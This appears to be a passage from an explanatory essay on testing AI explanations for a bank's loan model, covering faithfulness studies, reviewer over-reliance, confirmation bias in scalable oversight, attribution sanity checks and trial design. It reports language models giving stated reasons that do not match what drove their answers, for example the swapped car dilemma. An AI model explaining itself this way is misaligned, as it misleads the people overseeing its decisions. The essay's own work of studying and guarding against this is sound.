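These tests become less informative as models improve. If the colleague's opinion doesn't sway a newer model, its explanation has no influence to report. The bank then learns that the model resisted this cue, but not whether it would mention the postcode. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the developer's own tests: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." That was one developer's position a year ago, so it doesn't show what developers can test now.

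Mayne and colleagues also found an example that needed no planted cue. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle applied equally to both versions, so it could not explain the change. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. One pair is weak evidence, because a model's answers can vary by chance. Still, the example appears to closely resemble the loan case, with a respectable principle in place of the debt and gender in place of the postcode.

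### Testing whether explanations help predict a model

The same study provides the best evidence for self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model diagnoses heart disease mainly because of a patient's age, its explanation should lead a reader to expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

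They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including medical records, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The two cases in each pair differed in one or two features and came from real data, which avoided the strange inputs that artificial changes can produce. The model under test answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models, the predictors, then guessed how it would answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated

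gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain would be 30%, because the explanations would have removed 6 of every 20 errors.

Explanations helped predictors for every model, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The conclusion held when predictors read the reasoning text instead of the explanation meant for users. This is a reason not to dismiss reasoning text altogether, even if it is an incomplete record.

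The researchers called an explanation highly misleading when it led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

| Model | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% |

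The first two models are very small. Among the others, the most capable did not consistently have the lowest rates. A rate of 7% doesn't mean that the other 93% of explanations were faithful, because some of them may have misled three or four predictors or given them no useful information. But a model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict even when its explanation is faithful, so some of the failures may be due to inconsistent answers rather than the explanations.

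The researchers checked which features most often appeared in highly misleading explanations. When the model predicted people's incomes, the risk rose if the second case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in race, sex or age. They conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use complicated, relevant information, and that the results don't suggest an attempt to hide social bias. This is mildly reassuring about the postcode. However, explanations were much less useful for moral dilemmas (a gain of 6.0%) than for diabetes cases (42.8%), so a bank can't assume that the average applies to loans.

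Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These substitutes were slightly less useful, with the gain falling from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other families. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions, contrary to the claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* that they have no access to the processes behind their answers.

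But the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so an outsider explaining the same answer could have given the predictors most of what they learned. Such reasons should work well when a model decides in the usual way, but they seem least likely to help when it relies on something an outsider wouldn't think of, which is when a loan officer most needs the explanation. The study did not separate those cases. Its predictors were also language models, so it does not show whether a person would make better predictions or just feel persuaded.

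### Persuasive prose and familiar reasons

Several recent experiments have tested how written explanations affect people, but most did not vary whether an explanation matched the reasons people would have given themselves, so their results are about persuasive prose in general.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. They then gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether each answer was correct, whether it included supporting details, and whether it linked to sources.

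The supporting details made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Sources also increased acceptance of correct answers, though by less, and reduced acceptance of incorrect ones. When the details contradicted each other, people relied less on incorrect answers than when there were no details. The evidence for this last result is weaker because the researchers used naturally occurring contradictions, and only 3 of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contained one.

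The explanations in this study gave reasons why an answer was correct. They were not presented as descriptions of how the model had reached it, so the result about sources applies to the bank only in a limited way. A link to the applicant's payment history would let the officer confirm the two missed payments, but it would not show whether those payments or the postcode had decided the recommendation.

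Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of written explanation. Their participants had finished high school, and the questions came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could therefore follow an explanation but not check the answer. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
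|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation supporting the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that reasoning text and supporting explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table does not support this for reasoning text, since people accepted more correct answers and about the same share of wrong ones. The results for supporting explanations fit the claim better, but the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% is small. Each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce a difference of seven points. The encouraging result for arguments on both sides could also be due to chance.

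Participants said that the supporting explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text. The supporting explanation got the best rating even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written it after seeing R1's answer and had not done the reasoning itself. The researchers suspect that reasoning text persuades people when it resembles the steps a human expert would take, which would be an effect of familiarity, but they did not test this.

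Arguments written by a language model can sway people even on subjects they know well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers to common-sense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered those of right answers by 0.26 points in one set of questions and 0.44 in another, perhaps because people wondered why anyone would argue for something so obvious. The experiment shows that such arguments can change opinions, but it did not test whether they make reviewers accept an AI's mistakes, because participants had no AI decision to check.

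Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) report in *When AI Persuades* that people trusted misleading explanations about as much as sound ones, and that a small group came to trust AI more when the misleading explanations fitted their expectations.

*From Plausible to Actionable* cites these last two studies as evidence that self-explanations can persuade people of wrong answers. But Palta's team asked GPT-4o to argue for answers the researchers had chosen, and Fan's team studied explanations designed to mislead. Neither study tested an ordinary model's explanations of its own decisions. The observation that trust rose when explanations fitted expectations comes closest to confirmation bias from familiar reasons, but it concerns trust in AI generally and does not show whether those people accepted more mistakes.

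### When people check an answer they have already seen

An obvious remedy for misleading explanations is to have reviewers question the model or look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*. Scalable oversight means methods for checking AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them. The researchers told participants that the model was correct most of the time, but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, which had two possible answers each and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and the artificial language Lojban.

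In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions and stated how confident they were. They then questioned a chatbot and could revise their answers. Half first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The researchers hoped that considering both sides would reduce confirmation bias.

After using the chatbot, participants were right 71% of the time, which was significantly worse than the model alone. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but people who read them moved less towards the model's answer. On average, someone who started out 50% confident in the model's answer would have ended up at about 74% with the arguments and about 83% without them. The group with arguments was also more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

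The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions, combined what they learned from different questions, or both. But looking for contradictions might not work with a more consistent model. For example, a loan officer could question such a model at length and get the same explanation about debt every time.

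For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who worked on 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave their initial view, read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, and gave their view again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before deciding. One group also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list did not help. That group answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for the others. Experts judged only about 40% of the list's suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

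After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among people who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers attribute it to confirmation bias. They suggest that each claim people verified made them more confident in the model's conclusion, although a wrong answer can contain many true claims. An officer who checks the debt and the missed payments could make the same mistake, because both are real.

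This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. Participants might have found misleading evidence online even without seeing the model's answer. Ten other people researched the questions without AI help and also got 73% right, but the group was tiny and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. In a stronger test, researchers would randomly choose who sees the model's answer before doing research, then compare the two groups' confidence on the questions the model got wrong.

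The research also seemed to confirm a different belief from the one in the loan case. These participants knew little about the subjects and mostly took their view of the answer from the model, whereas a loan officer brings her own opinions about debt and postcodes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people defend a model's answer after accepting it than of how they respond to reasons they already held.

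### Giving the reviewer something besides the model's account

Presenting arguments for both answers is the most promising change to the prose itself, since it helped with wrong answers in Recchia's first experiment and may have done so in Palod's. But in Palta's study, reading both sides lowered the ratings of right answers by about 0.7 points and hardly changed those of wrong ones. Both arguments could also omit the feature that decided the outcome. The case for approving the loan might cite the applicant's savings, for example, leaving the officer with a balanced discussion that doesn't mention the postcode.

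If the bank keeps its scoring model, it can use a language model only to put the attribution into words. *From Plausible to Actionable* recommends this but warns that the language model may omit or invent causes, so it suggests restricting the format and checking the result. The bank's software could require a sentence on every feature whose attribution exceeds a set size, then verify that each sentence gives the right direction and amount. The officer would get readable prose, and an auditor would again have a full list to compare it with.

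If the language model makes the recommendation itself, the bank can still do as it did with the scoring model, trying other realistic postcodes and showing the results beside the explanation. Language models can give different answers to identical inputs and may react to trivial changes in wording, so the software should change only the postcode and run each version several times. The officer might then see that the model recommended rejection in 19 of 20 runs with the applicant's own postcode and in 4 of 20 with others, while its explanation mentions only debt and missed payments.

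## Testing an explanation display before reviewers depend on it

A bank that has chosen a display still doesn't know whether its loan officers will notice the postcode. It can test this in stages, starting with software checks and bringing in officers only if the explanation method passes. Without those checks, it could spend months testing a display whose scores were wrong.

### Checking the explanation method without people

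Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The tester replaces the weights with random ones and explains the same input again. The explanation should change, because the network no longer contains anything it learned. They illustrate this with a model that has only two inputs:

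f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A gradient explanation of this model is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights must change the explanation. If a method gives much the same explanation for a trained network and a random one, its output can't show what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized all the weights at once, then cumulatively, layer by layer, and then one layer at a time with the others unchanged. In a companion check, the tester shuffles the labels in the training data, trains a new model and compares the explanations. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that two methods that had done well on other measures, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or its training data.

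A bank could compare the order of the bars before and after randomization across a few hundred applications. It should do this for both the finished screen and the underlying scores. With a relevance filter, the bars would change but the list of features would stay the same.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be of little use. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate a method but doesn't prove that it is useless. A test model with a known shortcut, such as the coloured squares described earlier, gives more direct evidence of whether a method would find a shortcut like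 a postcode.

Attribution methods can also have biases of their own. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on artificial sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so no position deserved more credit than another. They recorded which item each of six attribution methods ranked highest and measured how unevenly these top-ranked items were spread over the 20 positions, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1.

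For sequences of full stops and commas, simple gradients scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, while LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07. Some of this unevenness may come from the models, which can react to position even after training on noise. But the methods gave different results for the same models, so at least some of them added bias. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it favoured was also the furthest from an even spread.

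Two common measures of faithfulness did not reveal the problem. They measure how much the prediction changes after removing either the highest-ranked words or all the other words. Both gave scores near zero for every method, as Kamp and colleagues had expected, because the models had learned nothing that removing words could affect.

A bank could run a similar check by training a copy of its model on shuffled repayment records and counting how often each column ranks first in the explanations for new applications. If debt ranks first far more often than the other columns, some of its prominence on the real screen may come from the explanation method or the type of model. Officers would find this hard to notice in ordinary use because they expect to see debt.

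### Building cases with good and bad reasons

To test the display with officers, the bank needs cases in which it knows both the right decision and the model's reasons. It can have a test model assess old loans that it granted, because it knows which of those borrowers repaid. However, those borrowers won't represent every applicant.

The bank plants a shortcut by training the test model on data in which certain postcodes nearly always go with default. It then checks each file by substituting other realistic postcodes and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The test needs files of four kinds:

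| | Model used expected reasons | Model used the planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | Officer should accept it | Officer should accept it but report the postcode |
| Wrong recommendation | Officer should correct it | Officer should correct it and report the postcode |

The test needs files in which the model reaches the right recommendation through the postcode, because accuracy cannot show whether officers noticed that shortcut. Suppose an officer judges ten files of each kind and gets every decision right from her own knowledge of lending, without looking at the explanations. Her accuracy is 100%, but she has reported none of the 20 shortcuts. A display that hid the postcode might even produce higher accuracy than one that showed it, because some officers who see the postcode will reject a recommendation that happens to be right.

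If the planted shortcut appeared only in wrong recommendations, officers could get credit for noticing the shortcut when they had noticed only the mistake. For example, an officer who thinks an applicant should get the loan may guess that something odd caused the rejection. If shortcuts appear in both right and wrong recommendations, the bank can distinguish officers' ability to spot a shortcut from their ability to spot a mistake.

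Before anyone sees an explanation, the bank should ask the officers which features they consider relevant, to learn whether the postcode is a model-only feature for them. It should also draw different files for different officers. The filter that Lai and colleagues tested improved decisions on randomly selected film reviews but not on a fixed set of 20, so a result from one small set of files may not hold for others.

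### Why an agreeable model makes a poor test

If a bank tests its displays on the model it already uses, whose reasons mostly match those of its officers, the test can favour the wrong explanation method, as González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) showed in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. For example, people more readily accept the valid argument "all cats are animals, no animals can fly, so no cats can fly" than the same argument about birds.

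Researchers asked 123 online workers to predict which words in a passage a model would choose as the answer to a question. Some saw the ten words that mattered most according to simple gradients, some saw the top ten according to integrated gradients, and the rest saw no explanation. One model was good at the task and usually gave the answer a person would give. Another followed an odd rule, choosing the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Some passages also contained a distractor, a sentence designed to fool models but not people.

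| Predictions that matched the model's answer | No explanation | Simple gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model, passages with distractors | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Odd model, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Odd model, passages with distractors | 12% | 72% | 63% |

A researcher who tested only the good model would have preferred integrated gradients, but with the odd model, people who saw simple gradients did better by 9 to 11 percentage points. Without explanations, participants rarely worked out the odd model's rule, even though they learned its answer after every question. They tended to give the true answer instead of the model's.

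In a second experiment, 48 people saw explanations from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. When they compared the good model with the odd one, they chose correctly 89% of the time with simple gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the researchers replaced the odd model with a mediocre one, whose answers were closer to what people expected, accuracy was 85% with simple gradients but 52% with integrated gradients, little better than chance. In this comparison, about half the comments from participants who saw integrated gradients said that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

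González and colleagues inferred belief bias from how often participants gave the true answer, rather than asking them what they believed. Other differences between the models may also have contributed to the reversal. Still, the results show that an explanation method can outperform others because people already know what the model will do. A planted shortcut guards against this because officers who rely on their own views won't expect the model to use it.

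Their other suggestions suit a bank less well. They recommend fictional subjects, which nobody has prior beliefs about, but the bank wants to know what happens when officers do. They also recommend removing time pressure because people fall back on their beliefs when they hurry. Loan officers do hurry, so testing them without their normal workload could make a display look safer than it is.

### Comparing displays

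The bank can randomly assign its officers to four groups. All of them see the application and the model's recommendation, and they differ only in what else is on the screen:

- no explanation
- the full attribution
- the selected display, with relevant features only
- the selected display with disagreements marked, including the postcode and its effect on the decision

Comparing the first two groups shows whether explanations help. Comparing the full attribution with the selected display shows what officers gain and lose from the selection. The last group shows whether marking disagreements makes up for the loss. The bank should assign individual officers at random, not whole branches, to avoid the difficulty that the employment experiment had with its six job centres.

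A fifth group with random explanations would also be useful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME heat maps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so much of the improvement may not have come from the explanation's content. Perhaps any highlight made people read more carefully. Without a random group, a bank could credit its display with an improvement that any coloured bars would have produced.

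### Measuring what officers notice

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | right final decisions ÷ all files |
| Over-reliance | wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations |
| Detection of model-only reasons | shortcut files in which the officer names the postcode ÷ all shortcut files |
| False alarms | other files in which she reports an unacceptable reason ÷ all other files |
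| Time | minutes per file |

The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because an officer who objects to every file will catch every shortcut. To measure either, the bank has to ask officers after each file whether the model used anything it shouldn't have, which may prompt them to look for shortcuts. Officers will therefore probably detect more shortcuts in the test than in daily work, but the comparison between displays should still be fair if every group gets the same question. The group without explanations will show how often officers name the postcode by guessing.

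Satisfaction ratings are easier to collect but can't replace these measures. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, without having assessed its advice. A relevance filter could produce exactly this reaction. An officer also can't be dissatisfied with the model's use of a postcode if she never saw it in the explanation. Questions about perceived understanding have the same weakness. The film-review filter made people feel that they understood the classifier better even where their decisions did not improve.

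The audit *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases involved payment fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw a risk score, either alone or with a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. The researchers used eight versions of these values, which differ in how they represent a missing feature. For example, one replaces it with zero and another with values from similar cases.

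No version reliably improved accuracy, but three substantially raised confidence, increasing the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58% compared with no explanation. The researchers reasonably warn of automation bias, but they report confidence and overall accuracy, not how often people accepted wrong predictions. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the version with the best estimate, the published standard error is compatible with odds of a right decision anywhere from 19% lower to 74% higher than without an explanation. The audit therefore can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy, but it does show that higher confidence isn't evidence of one.

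Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether common technical measures predicted how people would respond, and found that none was positively associated with clarity or confidence. One version of Shapley values concentrated the influence most strongly in a few features. Designers often assume this makes an explanation easier to read, but participants tended to rate that version as confusing. Everyone saw four bars, so this result concerns how evenly the scores were spread rather than how many features were listed. The bank can still use technical measures to check whether a method describes the model, but it has to test the explanations with officers to find out whether anyone benefits.

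### How much an explanation could help

If officers do no better with an explanation, the display may be bad, or there may have been little to gain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a way to tell these apart by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of whatever information is available. The method estimates three quantities:

- **Theoretical value:** how much better the ideal decision-maker does with the case file than with only the overall odds.
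- **Human-complementary value:** how much of that information people's decisions do not already capture.
- **Behavioural value:** how much people's decisions improve when they see the explanation.

Suppose 70% of borrowers repay, so a bank that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time. An ideal decision-maker with the full file would be right 82% of the time, and officers without explanations are right 78% of the time. The theoretical value is 12 points, of which officers have already gained 8, leaving a human-complementary value of 4. If a display raises their accuracy to 79%, its behavioural value is 1 point, which is a twelfth of the theoretical value but a quarter of what officers could still gain.

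Under this method, the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because software computes the explanation from the file and the prediction, which this decision-maker already uses perfectly. Explanations can help people only because people miss things. In two sets of product reviews that the researchers re-analysed, the explanations offered little that people hadn't already worked out, and none raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Experimenters could have predicted this from a pilot without explanations.

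A bank that used the method only for repayment decisions would put no value on detecting that the model had used the postcode when the recommendation was right. It should calculate a separate value for detecting whether the model used an unacceptable reason. The researchers ran a similar test of whether explanations of a network's internal features could reveal that its training data had included toxic comments. Showing the five most important features raised accuracy by 4 points, but a language model stood in for the human reviewers, so people might do better or worse.

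### How many officers the test needs

Suppose officers detect the shortcut in 60% of files with the full attribution, and the bank wants to know if the selected display lowers this to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a fall this large if it exists. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

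where *p*₁ is 0.60, *p*₂ is 0.45 and *p̄* is their average, 0.525. This gives

n = (1.384 + 0.588)² / 0.15² ≈ 173

If each officer makes several judgements, they won't be independent, because some officers are more observant than others. With *m* judgements per officer and a correlation of ρ between judgements by the same person, the bank has to multiply the required number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For ten judgements and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 329 judgements from 33 officers. Four groups would need 132 officers. All ten judgements must be of shortcut files, because detection can't be measured on the others, so each officer will review more than ten files in total.

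Giving each officer more files only partly reduces the number of officers needed. With 20 shortcut files each, a group still needs 26 officers, and it needs at least 18 however many files each one reviews. If the correlation is 0.3, a group needs about 65 officers with ten files each. A pilot can provide a rough estimate of the correlation before the bank commits itself.

A smaller bank could test only the full attribution and the selected display, which would take 66 officers. It could also show every officer each display in random order, as the Shapley audit did, and compare each officer's performance across displays. This usually needs fewer people, but an officer who has seen the postcode marked in one display will probably look for it in the next.

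A much smaller test can look reassuring but provide very little evidence. In *XGUARDIAN*, Zhang, Sun and Qian (2026) describe a system that detects cheating in shooting games and explains its decisions with SHAP. To test whether the explanations might lead reviewers to confirm false accusations, they had four former reviewers judge six players. The system had wrongly flagged two of these players, who were skilled but innocent. The reviewers saw explanations for only one of the two, and all four correctly cleared him. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the explanations had not misdirected the reviewers' decisions.

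That conclusion is true of those four judgements, but it is weak evidence of how reviewers would do on other cases. If explanations misled reviewers 30% of the time, all four reviewers would still be right about 24% of the time. All four also judged the same player, who may have been easy to clear. The user study was a small part of a paper about detecting cheats, but it did produce a useful warning, since two reviewers were less confident about the innocent player when they saw the explanation.

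Before its own test, the bank should write down which result would make it reject a display. Otherwise, if the selected display saves a minute per file but detection falls by 15 points, whoever wants to launch it can decide afterwards that time mattered more. The bank should also choose one main comparison in advance, because making several increases the probability that at least one will show a difference by chance.

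### Checking the display during use

Officers may behave differently once the display is routine, so the bank needs to keep checking. It can seed their queues with invented applications in which the model is known to have relied on a shortcut. Officers should know that these files exist but not which ones they are, and the software must remove them before anyone sends a letter or lends money.

Measuring the detection rate reliably with seeded cases takes time. If the bank seeds 20 files a month and officers detect 60% of the shortcuts, the margin of error for one month is about 21 percentage points. After a year and 240 files, it is about 6 points, or somewhat more because the same officers judge many of the files. The bank should therefore not redesign its display after one bad month unless the drop in detection is very large.

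It can also record how often officers override the model at different levels of overlap, for example when model-only features account for less than 5%, 5% to 25%, or more than 25% of the absolute attribution. If officers override 4% of recommendations at every level, they may not be noticing the unfamiliar features, or they may have considered and accepted them. Their answers to the question about the postcode can help distinguish these two possibilities. If they override far more often when overlap is low, the display is affecting their decisions, but not necessarily for the better, as the employment counsellors showed.

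The bank can check an override against later repayments only when an officer approved an applicant whom the model would have rejected. A second officer could review a sample of the other overrides without seeing the model's recommendation, though she may share the first officer's beliefs.

Several patterns should prompt the bank to change the display or the process around it:

| What the bank observes | Possible cause | What to try |
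|---|---|---|
| Detection on seeded files stays well below the test result | Officers have stopped reading the line about unexpected features | Ask for the officer's own reasons before showing the recommendation |
| Officers call the postcode acceptable even in seeded files where it isn't | They click "yes" automatically, or don't know what the postcode stands for | State the link with race or income beside the bar |
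| False alarms rise | The threshold for listing a feature is too low | Raise it, then check how many real cases the display now misses |
| The space for unexpected features is almost always empty | Officers have added too many features to the bank's list | Review the additions and remove those nobody investigated |
| Overrides are frequent when overlap is low, but often wrong | The unexpected feature distracts officers from the rest of the file | Explain why the model might use it and give officers feedback on outcomes |

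A retrained model needs new software checks even if none of these patterns has appeared, because it may have learned a different shortcut that none of the seeded files contains.
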